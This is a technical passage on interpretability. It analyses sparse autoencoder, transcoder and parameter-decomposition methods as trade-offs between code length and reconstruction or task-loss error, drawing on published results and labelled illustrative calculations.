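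This makes curvature a plausible source of the constant in the scaling law. Zaher and colleagues could estimate the constant at only six layers of the Gemma models, and it was larger at the more curved layers. They argue that a combination of a few directions is flat and can't follow a bend, so some error would remain even with infinitely many latents. The circle is a counterexample, because one active latent at a time can reach any accuracy if there are enough latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also concludes that curvature alone does not establish a permanent error. In its conclusion, *The Geometric Wall* claims only that error falls slowly at the widths people can train. The slow fall may partly reflect training, because the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries received less training for their size than the smaller ones.

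Tiling would also show up in the measurements of linear and nonlinear error. With 16 latents around a circle, a linear map from the activation predicts only about 1% of the residual, so nearly all of the error is nonlinear. Doubling the latents would cut that error to about a quarter. In the middle layers of Gemma, wider dictionaries barely changed the nonlinear error. If curved features cause that error, either the SAEs aren't tiling them or the features have so many dimensions that the extra latents make little difference. On an eight-dimensional surface, doubling the latents would reduce the error by only about 16%.

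## Measuring error by its effect on the model's output

Squared error weights every direction of an activation equally, but some directions may determine the next token while others hardly affect it. Reconstructing the unimportant ones accurately uses bits without improving the model's predictions. Task-loss distortion avoids this by measuring only how much the reconstruction changes those predictions. Calculations without a named source are again illustrations, not published results.

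### Splicing

To splice an SAE into a model, researchers run the model on ordinary text up to the chosen layer, replace each activation x with its reconstruction x̂, and run the remaining layers from there with their weights unchanged. At each token, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token y. If p is the original distribution and q is the distribution after splicing, the KL divergence is

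KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂(p(y) / q(y))

This is the number of extra bits per token that a code designed for q would use on tokens drawn from p. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

The cross-entropy increase depends only on the token that actually came next in the text. It is the average amount by which splicing raises −log₂ of that token's probability. If the text were sampled from the model's own predictions, this average would equal the KL divergence. With real text the two can differ. Suppose the model gives Paris 50%, London 40% and Rome 10%, and splicing swaps the probabilities of London and Rome. If the next word is Paris, the cross-entropy does not change, but the KL divergence is 0.6 bits.

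Many papers report "loss recovered" instead, which compares splicing with a much more destructive change, usually replacing the whole activation with zeros:

loss recovered = 1 − (spliced loss − original loss) / (zeroed loss − original loss)

The fraction of loss recovered tends to make an SAE look better than it is. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports an SAE that raises the cross-entropy of GPT-2 small by 0.145 nats, from 3.139. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) If zeroing the activation left the model guessing uniformly among its 50,257 tokens, the loss would be 10.82 nats, and the SAE would recover 98% of the increase. Yet the same SAE raises the model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss in nats, by 16%.

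### Task loss as a weighted squared error

For small errors, the KL divergence is a squared error with a different weight for each direction. Write e for x̂ − x, and expand the log-probability of each possible next token around the original activation:

log p(y|x + e) ≈ log p(y|x) + g·e + ½ e′He

Here g is the gradient of log p(y|x), H is its matrix of second derivatives, and both depend on y. The KL divergence is minus the average change in log-probability, weighted by p. Because probabilities always sum to 1, the average of g is zero and the average of H is minus the average of gg′. What remains, in nats, is

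KL ≈ ½ e′Fe, where F = Σ p(y|x) gg′

F is the Fisher information of the output, pulled back to the layer. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the model's logits (its scores before they become probabilities) with respect to the activation, then F = J′(diag(p) − pp′)J. Each eigenvalue of F is the weight on squared error along its eigenvector. Some papers use KL(q‖p) instead of KL(p‖q), but both have the same approximation for small errors.

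Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and the difference between their logits is w·x for some vector w of length 1. If the first token has probability p, then F = p(1 − p)ww′. An error of 0.1 along w changes the output by 0.00125 nats when p is 50%, but by only 0.00005 nats when p is 99%, because the same change in logits affects a confident prediction less. An error perpendicular to w doesn't change the output. The weight given to an error therefore depends on the context as well as the error's direction.

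Errors at different tokens also interact, because later tokens attend to earlier ones. When researchers splice reconstructions into a whole passage, e must include the errors at every token. If n tokens share the same error and their effects on a prediction add up, the damage grows with n², rather than with n as it would for independent errors of the same size. An SAE that repeats the same mistake can therefore do more harm than its squared error suggests.

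### Bits where the model is sensitive

The weights change which code is best. To minimise a weighted squared error, multiply each direction's variance by its weight and apply reverse water-filling to the results. Dividing by the weight then gives the error to allow:

error in a direction = the smaller of its variance and θ / weight

Suppose the directions of the source with variances of 16, 4 and 1 have weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, respectively, so the output is least sensitive to the strongest direction. The table compares the best uses of 3 bits. Task loss is the weighted sum of the errors, without the factor of ½.

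| Variance | Weight | Squared-error optimum: bits | Error | Task optimum: bits | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 0.34 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.66 | 0.1 |
| Total error | | | 3 | | 11.1 |
| Task loss | | | 1.11 | | 0.30 |

The task optimum leaves 53% of the variance unexplained, compared with 14% for the squared-error optimum, but its task loss is little more than a quarter as large. A code designed for squared error would need 5.83 bits to reduce the task loss to 0.30. If only squared error mattered, 0.70 bits would be enough to reach a total error of 11.1.

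This example uses unequal weights so that the two optima differ. With equal weights, they would coincide. In a real network, the difference depends on whether the model relies most on the directions in which its activations vary most. Researchers have studied this by perturbing activations and observing how the output changes.

### Whether SAE errors are unusually harmful

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that reconstruction errors from SAEs on GPT-2 small were "pathological". He compared each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities more at every layer tested, with a KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as large. If this comparison were fair, it would mean that SAEs concentrate their errors where the model is most sensitive.

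The comparison's weakness was its random points, which lay equally in every direction even though activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, instead generated random activations r with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and moved the original activation x towards them. But the direction from x to r is r − x, so moving towards r also subtracts some of the original activation, which is unusually damaging in itself.

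Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, removed this component by using the difference between two random activations, neither of which was the original. They also tried the difference between two unrelated real activations. Averaged over about 2 million tokens, these perturbations had effects much closer to those of SAE errors. At layer 6, SAEs with different values of L0 had nearly the same KL divergence as the covariance-matched perturbations, but the agreement varied considerably between layers. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier report saying he is less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

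A calculation shows how the choice of baseline could produce Gurnee's result. In the earlier example, ten of 768 directions hold 95% of the variance. Suppose errors in those ten directions affect the output with a weight of 1, and errors in the other 758 with a weight of 0.2. Random errors spread over all directions then have an average weight of 0.21. Errors distributed like the activations have an average weight of 0.96, so they do about 4.6 times as much damage at the same size.

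Lee and Heimersheim's result makes SAE errors less mysterious, but matching the new baseline does not show that SAEs distribute their error well. An ideal code for squared error would allocate its bits to the strongest directions, so its errors would not be distributed like the activations. If it left 7% of the variance unexplained in this example, most of its error would be in the weak directions, with an average weight of 0.43. Its errors would do less than half the damage of errors that matched the new baseline.

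Engels and colleagues restored the linear and nonlinear components of the reconstruction error separately and found that both affect the model's output.

### Plateaus

Under the quadratic approximation, doubling a small error quadruples the KL divergence. Heimersheim and Mendel found that the divergence can stay close to zero as the error grows, and then rise. They perturbed the last token's activation at an early layer of GPT-2 small, in passages of 10 tokens. When they rotated a real activation towards a random one while keeping its length constant, the KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random activation, the divergence rose immediately.

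They suggest that networks in superposition suppress small amounts of interference, which would make real activations resistant to small errors spread over many features. They also acknowledge that the explanation may be trivial, such as the model behaving oddly on unfamiliar activations.

Lee and Heimersheim saw a similar pattern at layer 6 when they extended SAE errors beyond their actual length. The KL divergence was flat at first and then rose roughly linearly. The Fisher weights describe only the flat region around the original activation, so they can badly underestimate the damage from a larger error. The weights show which errors matter when all errors are small, but measuring the actual loss still requires splicing.

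Plateaus also make a task-loss tolerance less predictable. *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge* describes interpolations between two inputs in which the output barely changes for most of the way and then shifts suddenly. If an SAE's reconstruction falls near one of these shifts, a small increase in squared error could change the model's prediction completely.

Reconstructions may not benefit from plateaus as much as real activations do. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested artificial activations made from SAE latents. Giving them realistic statistical and geometric properties made them behave more like real activations, but they still lacked the characteristic plateaus. These were not reconstructions of particular activations, so the result doesn't directly measure the effect of splicing. It does suggest that a realistic-looking list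 of latents can miss something that makes the model robust to noise.

### Training an SAE on the output

Since squared error can direct bits to unimportant parts of the activation, Braun and colleagues trained "end-to-end" SAEs to preserve the model's output. These minimise the KL divergence between the original and spliced models' outputs plus an L1 penalty, with the language model's own weights frozen. A second version adds the squared error at every later layer, to encourage the spliced model's activations to stay close to the original's.

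They trained these SAEs and ordinary "local" ones on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of 46,080 latents and 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each. The table lists three SAEs they chose because their cross-entropy increases are similar. For illustration, the last column applies the loose bound from earlier to the number of latents in use, with 7 bits per value.

| SAE | L0 | Latents in use | Cross-entropy increase (nats) | Bits per token |
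|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 1,504 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 589 |
| End-to-end plus later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 768 |

The end-to-end SAE raises cross-entropy about as little as the local one, with well under half as many active latents. At equal L0, between 50 and 300, both new kinds of SAE had less than 45% of the local SAE's cross-entropy increase. A larger dictionary or twice as much data did not noticeably improve the local SAEs. The bit counts assume that all three SAEs can tolerate the same rounding, which would need checking, but rounding the end-to-end SAE's 27.5 values more finely could hardly add enough bits to close a gap of more than 900.

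The end-to-end latents also pointed in more distinct directions. The cosine similarity between each latent and its closest neighbour in the dictionary was on average 0.166 higher in the local SAE. Some of the local SAE's latents may therefore encode fine distinctions that hardly affect the output. Adding the later-layer errors to the training loss reduced the difference to 0.04, so much of the difference depends on how closely the SAE has to preserve the model's later-layer activations.

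Lee and Heimersheim expected individual end-to-end latents to have stronger effects on the output, but did not find this. When they pushed activations along single latent directions from SAEs with an L0 of about 30, the plain end-to-end SAE's latents had the weakest effect. This doesn't contradict the advantage in splicing, because the test used latents that were not active in the passage, and a latent could be important in its usual context but have little effect elsewhere. Lee and Heimersheim also caution that comparing the SAEs at the same L0 may be unfair, and suggest that end-to-end latents may be spread more evenly over all directions, including ones the model ignores.

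End-to-end training is expensive, taking 2 to 3.5 times as long in Braun and colleagues' experiments. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the benefit comes from a short finish. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual, then used the following loss for only the last 25 million tokens:

½(‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL), with α = squared error / KL

This is 0.5% to 10% of a typical training budget, and it cut the cross-entropy increase by 20% to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents per token, but did worse with 20. It took about half as long, and the reduction in time could exceed 90% where ordinary training can reuse stored activations.

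Recomputing α for each batch keeps the two terms equal in size, which matters because Karvonen saw their ratio vary from 50 to 1,000 between settings. If α is held fixed while computing the gradient, each step moves in the direction that reduces log(squared error) + log(KL). The exchange rate is then a 1% cut in one for a 1% cut in the other. This is convenient for balancing training, but it doesn't establish how many bits either cut is worth.

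With a TopK SAE, fine-tuning leaves L0 unchanged, so cross-entropy falls without any increase in bits as measured by the loose bound. The original SAE was therefore well above the lowest task loss available at its rate. Karvonen also tried small linear adapters and adjustments to the language model's weights. Each helped alone, but combining them with fine-tuning added little. Even a rank-2 adapter applied to the SAE gave more than half of the benefit. This would make sense if ordinary training leaves a few systematic errors in directions that strongly affect the output.

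### How few bits a compressor needs

An SAE's code has to consist of a few latents that people can try to interpret. Comparing it with a compressor that has no such restriction gives some idea of how many bits this requirement adds. De Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, built such a compressor for running a model across two devices, where one runs the early layers and sends the activations to the other, which runs the rest.

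Their system rounds each token's 768 activation numbers to integers. A small network then summarises them in 24 integers, which the sender transmits first. The receiver uses this summary and those of earlier tokens to predict a mean and variance for each of the 768 numbers, so numbers close to their predicted means take few bits to send. Training minimises a weighted sum of the model's cross-entropy and the total number of bits.

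In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, the compressed activations took 156 bits per token after block 3 of 12, at a perplexity of 20.64. They took 356 bits after block 6, at a perplexity of 20.89, and 433 bits after block 9, at 20.97. Without compression, the model used 12,288 bits per token and had a perplexity of 20.71. The public GPT-2 SAE discussed earlier takes 1,405 bits by the loose bound, or about 1,103 with set coding, and its codes still lose some predictive accuracy.

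This is not a fair measure of how much an SAE wastes, because de Andrade and colleagues trained the language model from scratch with the penalty on bits. The model could learn activations that were easy to compress, whereas an SAE has to work with the activations of an existing model. When they ran standard lossless compression programs on a model trained without the penalty, the best reduction was less than 4%. Their learned compressor also uses earlier tokens to predict the current one, while an SAE's code describes each token separately.

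A receiver with a copy of the early layers could in principle recompute every activation exactly from the text, which takes far fewer bits to send than a sparse code. Naming one of 50,257 tokens takes 15.6 bits, and a code based on GPT-2's own predictions would average about 4.5 bits per token at the loss Braun and colleagues report. Neither message would explain anything about the activation. A sparse code takes hundreds of bits because it describes the activation as a sum of latents, so its length is a poor measure of how much information the activation contains.

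The increase with depth supports this distinction. Later activations are computed from earlier ones, so the ideal number of bits can't increase from block to block. De Andrade and colleagues attribute the increase to the limits of their compressor. Later activations are more spread out and have a more complicated distribution, so a fixed type of compressor needs more bits for them. A more elaborate compressor that could also use the previous activations did worse than the simple one, which they think is because it was harder to train well on a limited sample. So a higher rate for an SAE at a later layer wouldn't mean that the layer contains more information.

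### Why the loss can't simply join the rate

Cross-entropy and code length are both measured in bits, but choosing the SAE with the lowest sum of the two would be a mistake, because the lowest sum would come from sending nothing and guessing. A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so no description of the activation can reduce the loss by more than that. A 1,405-bit code would therefore always add more to the sum than it removed. Using more text wouldn't help, because the sender has to transmit a new sparse code for every token.

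This seems to conflict with a theorem of Dubois and colleagues, in which a bit of prediction loss is worth exactly one bit of code. They consider a whole set of possible tasks and limit the additional loss on the worst one. For tasks that ignore certain changes to the input, such as the order of coin flips, the fewest bits needed are

rate = H(M) − δ

where H(M) is the entropy of everything in the input that could matter to any of the tasks, and δ is the additional loss allowed. The hardest task is to identify M itself, so leaving out a bit of M costs a bit on that task. An SAE describes much more than a single next-token prediction needs, and usually does so inefficiently, so most of its bits have no such one-for-one return. For a single known task, Dubois and colleagues note that the cheapest message is the compressed prediction itself. A sender could skip the activation and transmit the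 model's output, which would be useless for understanding how the model produced it.

The learned compressor gives an example of an actual exchange rate. De Andrade and colleagues report results for four versions of their simple compressor after block 6, and the illustration below converts the perplexities to bits of cross-entropy.

| Change in rate (bits per token) | Reduction in cross-entropy (bits per token) | Code bits per bit of cross-entropy |
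|---|---|---|
| 217 to 228 | 0.020 | about 550 |
| 228 to 273 | 0.050 | about 900 |
| 273 to 356 | 0.025 | about 3,400 |

Each further improvement of the same size in prediction takes more code bits than the last, as expected on a rate-distortion curve. The stopping point depends on how many extra code bits one will accept for each bit of reduction in cross-entropy. With a limit of 1,000, it is 273 bits per token, but there is no theoretical reason to choose that limit.

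One can instead set a limit on task loss, as in the selection rule of Ayonrinde and colleagues. A tolerance of 0.15 nats admits all three SAEs from Braun and colleagues, of which the plain end-to-end SAE has the shortest code. A tolerance of 0.13 nats admits only the end-to-end SAE that also matches later layers. If task loss is weighed against code length instead of limited, that version's extra 179 bits are justified only if one bit of cross-entropy counts for more than about 6,500 bits of code. The local SAE is never selected under either method, because the plain end-to-end SAE has both a shorter code and a slightly lower loss.

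### The right output by another route

A low task loss does not guarantee that the model is computing its answer in the usual way. Suppose an activation contains two copies of the same number, (a, a), and the output depends only on their sum. The reconstruction (2a, 0) leaves the output unchanged, although its squared error equals the activation's squared length. If a averages zero, the FVU is 1 and the task loss is 0. A researcher could not learn from this reconstruction how the model uses the second copy.

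Braun and colleagues found signs of such rerouting. Their plain end-to-end SAE matched the output about as well as the local one, but its squared error was much higher at every later layer. Its latents were also not robust across random seeds, which suggests that many different codes can produce nearly the same output. The version that penalises later-layer errors was designed to prevent rerouting, and its reconstruction errors in the last layers were very close to the local SAE's. In the table above, it uses 179 more bits per token than the plain end-to-end SAE, though its loss is also lower.

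This answers the objection well, but it brings back squared error at later layers. Those layers may contain details that the output doesn't need, and the SAE now has to preserve some of them. The researcher must also choose how heavily to weight these errors against the KL divergence. Karvonen's mixture, which keeps the squared error at the SAE's own layer, involves a similar compromise.

### Failures that an average hides

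Like an average squared error, an average splicing score can hide rare failures. If an SAE omits a feature that matters on one token in 10,000, and the loss on that token rises by 5 bits, the average loss rises by 0.0005 bits. That would be too small to notice next to the 0.21 bits that the local SAE in the table adds on average. The omission could still be the most important failure for someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

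De Andrade and colleagues' results include a milder example, in which compression after block 3 left perplexity slightly better than in the uncompressed model but reduced accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of understanding a passage's wider context, from 29.6% to 27.1%. With a different compressor after block 6, perplexity was worse, at 21.15, but LAMBADA accuracy was 29.5%. Average loss was therefore not a reliable guide to this ability, at least for differences of this size.

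Researchers can respond by reporting the worst tokens as well as the average, or by setting separate tolerances for particular tasks. Dubois and colleagues' worst-case criterion goes furthest, because it limits the additional loss on every task in a chosen set. It requires more bits as the set grows, and researchers must choose the tasks in advance, so the set may not include a test for a dangerous behaviour that nobody knows about.

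### Converting loss into training compute

The same increase in loss may also reflect different amounts of damage in different models. A strong model can have many mechanisms that contribute to a prediction, so splicing might disable most of them and still leave common words easy to predict. In a weaker model, the same increase could reflect less damage. KL divergence has the same problem, because it measures the change in the output rather than how much of the model's internal structure survives.

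*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* measures error by how much training compute a model would need to reach the spliced model's loss, which is more informative. When an SAE with 16 million latents was spliced into GPT-4, the loss corresponded to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. A loss-recovered score can be close to 100% in such a case, because it compares the increase in loss with the increase from removing the whole activation.

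Suppose loss falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.05. If splicing raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.15, the equivalent compute is about 38% of the original. If it raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.15, the equivalent compute is about 24% of the original. The same increase of 0.15 is more serious for the better model because it would take more compute to reverse.

Converting loss to equivalent training compute requires a reliable scaling curve for similar models, which is often unavailable. A spliced model may also fail in different ways from a smaller model with the same average loss, so matching the loss of a model trained with 10% of the compute doesn't mean that the SAE captured 10% of the features. For SAEs on a single model, the conversion preserves their ranking, because a higher loss always corresponds to less compute. It can change how much a researcher is willing to sacrifice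 for a further reduction in loss, especially when splicing in an SAE that seemed nearly perfect raises the loss to that of a model trained with a small fraction of the compute.

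## Leftover error in circuits and parameter decompositions

An SAE describes one activation at a time. To explain how a model produces an output, researchers also have to describe how the parts of many activations affect one another. The rate must then cover connections as well as latents, and every layer and token has its own residual. As before, figures without a named source are illustrations.

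### Error nodes

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the outputs of every attention layer and multilayer perceptron (MLP) in Pythia-70M, and on the residual stream, the running total to which these layers add their outputs. (The "residual" in its name does not refer to an SAE's residual.) Since an activation always equals its reconstruction plus its residual, they could draw the model's computation as a graph with a node for each active latent and an "error node" for each residual. The full graph reproduces the model's output exactly, however poor the SAEs are. The residuals contained 1% to 15% of the variance.

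To find the part of the graph behind a behaviour, they choose a score, such as the difference between the log-probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The teacher". A node's effect is the change in this score when the node takes the value it would have had after "The teachers". They estimate these effects from gradients and keep the nodes with the largest ones. They then fix all the other nodes at their average values and measure how much of the score survives:

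faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Marks and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair, because an error node is a whole vector and a neuron is a single number. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform, while removing those of the attention layers and MLPs did less harm.

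A rough calculation shows how unfair the comparison could be. Activations in Pythia-70M have 512 numbers, and each dictionary has 32,768 latents, so a latent takes 22 bits by the loose bound and a neuron takes 16. If a raw activation takes 7 bits per number, a residual with 10% of its variance takes about 5.3 bits per number at the same precision, or about 2,730 bits in total, as much as 124 latents. A circuit of 90 latents and eight error nodes would therefore take about as many bits as one of 1,500 neurons, before counting connections.

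Counting the bits needed to encode each full residual may be too strict here, because the rest of the circuit responds to only a few directions of each residual. If an error node feeds 20 later latents, its contributions to them are 20 numbers, or 140 bits at 7 bits each. Encoding only those numbers would preserve the circuit's output and keep the circuit's description short, but they would be unexplained constants.

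A small graph is not necessarily faithful either. Marks and colleagues studied agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", and raised the threshold until the graph was small enough to label by hand. The resulting graph had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), from Anthropic, applied a similar idea using transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input through sparse latents, so it can replace the MLP. In the paper's cross-layer version, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder had 10 million latents, an L0 of 88 and a normalised error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest had 30 million latents, an L0 of 235 and an error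 of 21.7%.

Replacing every MLP in the 18-layer model, with no correction for error, left the most likely next token unchanged on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The method for studying a single prompt instead adds every reconstruction error back and holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values, so all activations and outputs match the original model's exactly. The resulting attribution graph shows how much each node contributes to each later one. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so tracing an output backwards stops at any error node it reaches.

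Two scores measure how much the graph relies on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from latents or prompt tokens, weighted by how much each node influences the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so 39% of the influence started at error nodes. Separate transcoders for each layer had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37.

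Longer paths probably explain most of this difference, since each step is another chance to reach an error node. On a different prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. If 80% of inputs are explained at each of 2.3 steps, about 60% of the influence reaches the prompt, and 78% over 3.7 steps gives about 40%. The close match to the reported scores is partly luck, but it suggests that a modest error at each node can leave much of a long computation unexplained. (Both scores ignore the signs of contributions, so they don't give the share of the output that would disappear without the error nodes.)

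An attribution graph is too large to read even without its error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They count the pruned nodes as error, which gives a rate-distortion curve with the number of nodes as the rate. The table uses their figures for one prompt about an acronym.

| Nodes kept | Completeness | Extra nodes per percentage point gained |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 | |
| 55 | 0.70 | 2.3 |
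| 137 | 0.83 | 6.3 |
| 236 | 0.87 | 25 |

Counting only the nodes leaves out most of the message, because pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. For a graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 connections, identifying the connections and sending their strengths would take about 184,000 bits, compared with about 9,000 for the nodes. A receiver with the transcoder and the model could compute the strengths, but only with the attention patterns for that prompt, which the graph doesn't explain either. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter in front of 1945 but didn't show how the model selected 1945 as the correct year. Frozen attention is therefore another part of the computation that the graph takes as given.

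Adding residuals back makes the graph exact for only one prompt. If a researcher changes an earlier latent, the graph's error nodes stay fixed, but the model's residuals would change. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of such changes in the graph and in the model. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they had lower reconstruction error.

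### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which treats all the weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of components. If the sum is exact, error appears only when the network runs with just the few components that matter for a given input, which APD chooses using gradients. The stated aim is to minimise the description length of the components used per input. In three toy networks, APD recovered the known mechanisms with small errors. But each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the researcher has to choose the number of active components in advance.

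Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. Their method (SPD) writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. For each input, a small network predicts every component's causal importance, g, between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the component by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

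where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength. The output should remain the same in every case.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces the successor, VPD, which also searches for the strengths that change the output most. For each matrix, VPD puts whatever the components fail to capture into a leftover matrix, Δ, so the components and Δ add up exactly to the original matrix. The importance of Δ is always zero, so the network should work without it.

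The table sorts the training terms of the three methods into rate and distortion.

| Term | Methods | What it penalises | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | APD, SPD | Squared difference between the weights and the sum of components | Distortion, in the weights |
| Size of Δ | VPD | The same difference, kept as a leftover matrix | Distortion, in the weights |
| Minimality | APD | Change in output when only the top components run | Distortion, in the output |
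| Stochastic reconstruction | SPD, VPD | Change in output under random partial removal (SPD also tests one layer at a time) | Distortion, in the output |
| Adversarial reconstruction | VPD | Change in output under the most damaging removal found | Distortion, in the output |
| Simplicity | APD | The rank of the active components, through a proxy | Rate, per component |
| Importance minimality | SPD, VPD | The importances, each raised to a power and summed | Rate, as a proxy for L0 |
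| Frequency minimality | VPD | Importance, with extra weight on components in frequent use | Rate, indirectly |

APD's minimality term is a distortion because the number of active components is already fixed. Despite the similar name, importance minimality in SPD and VPD is a rate. SPD and VPD don't need a direct penalty on rank because all their components have rank one.

VPD's frequency term multiplies each use of a component by log₂(1 + n), where n is roughly the number of tokens in the batch that use it. A component used on 1,000 tokens has a penalty of about 9,970, while two components used on 500 tokens each have a penalty of about 8,970 in total. The term therefore rewards splitting a component that does two unrelated jobs. It doesn't measure the number of bits needed to name a component, which would be lower for common ones.

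*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) returns to measuring distortion in activations. It uses rank-one components to reconstruct the output of each weight matrix, much as an SAE reconstructs an activation.

### What happens to the inactive components

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices (all but the embeddings) into components, of which 9,972 remained in use. An average token needed 205 of them. Specifying which 205 takes about 1,436 bits, more than the 1,103 bits for the GPT-2 SAE with set coding, but the 1,436 bits cover every layer. The message includes no activation values, because a receiver with the text can compute them by running the chosen components. The bit count leaves out Δ, which has as many numbers as the original matrices, about 28 million.

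The distortion depends on how the inactive components are handled. The original model's cross-entropy was 2.71. With every component at full strength and only Δ missing, it was 2.72. Random partial removal raised it to 2.84, and removing every component with an importance of zero raised it to 2.94. These three losses correspond to 82%, 27% and 12% of the original model's training compute. Bushnaq and colleagues compare these figures favourably with the 10% for the GPT-4 SAE, which replaced only one layer, but note that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute similarly well.

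Searching for damaging combinations gave much worse results. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80, and 25.3 after 160.

Testing combinations of components that would never occur in normal use rules out useless decompositions that a weaker test would accept. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate component for every training input, each built to give the right output for that input alone. This lookup table has nothing to do with how the network works, but it passes perfectly if the test always removes all the inactive components together. It fails if the test can leave some of them in. The stricter test also catches pairs of components that cancel each other, which a method could otherwise remove together and call unimportant. However, Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every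 possible attack, and how much robustness to require remains a matter of judgement.

How the components outside an explanation are removed can greatly change how simple the explanation looks. For the prompt "< u , v >", Bushnaq and colleagues found a graph of just 14 components that predicts the closing bracket after "v". It works when the other components are absent, but fails completely when they are removed adversarially. Another graph, which predicts the bracket earlier, after "u", was pruned with adversarial removal taken into account and had 162 components. The two graphs explain different predictions, so the difference in size is only suggestive, but the researchers themselves call the 14-component account very incomplete.

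The choice of test also affects comparisons with transcoders. When each method used its usual training objective, VPD increased cross-entropy less than transcoders did at the same sparsity, under three ways of counting active parts. With matched objectives, VPD no longer had a clear advantage, although it held up better under tests that differed from its training.

### Models trained to be simple

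In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoid the residual by training a simpler model. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. These sparse weights are the whole model, so there is no residual from a decomposition. The error appears instead as lost capability. At a fixed total number of parameters, making the weights sparser led to smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss.

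"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" measured circuit size on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, it looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 when every node outside the circuit was held at its average value. This criterion is lossy, and its rate is the number of connections between nodes. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

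Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights did better on both capability and circuit size, but identifying those weights takes more bits in a larger model. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, identifying each nonzero weight takes about 11.4 bits, and doubling the total number of weights while keeping the same number nonzero adds one more bit for each. If storing each value takes another 16 bits, the full description grows by less than 4%, which seems worthwhile for the improvement.

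The small circuits also made it possible to predict a failure. One model computed a list's nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole context, so a longer list should dilute the signal. Longer lists did dilute it, and they also caused failures in dense models of similar capability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights have interpretable roles on their own, far more than in dense models.

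Understanding a sparse model does not explain the dense model that people use. Gao and colleagues describe sparse training as extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to reach the capabilities of the best models. They have also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. The bridges are a kind of SAE, and their training penalises both squared error in translation and changes in the dense model's output. Explaining an existing model this way therefore reintroduces the residual.

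### Charging for the worst case

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use the strictest penalty for error. They turn an explanation of a network into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. The proof assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that would reduce accuracy most. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), this method can assess the accuracy and simplicity of any causal explanation, however researchers found it.

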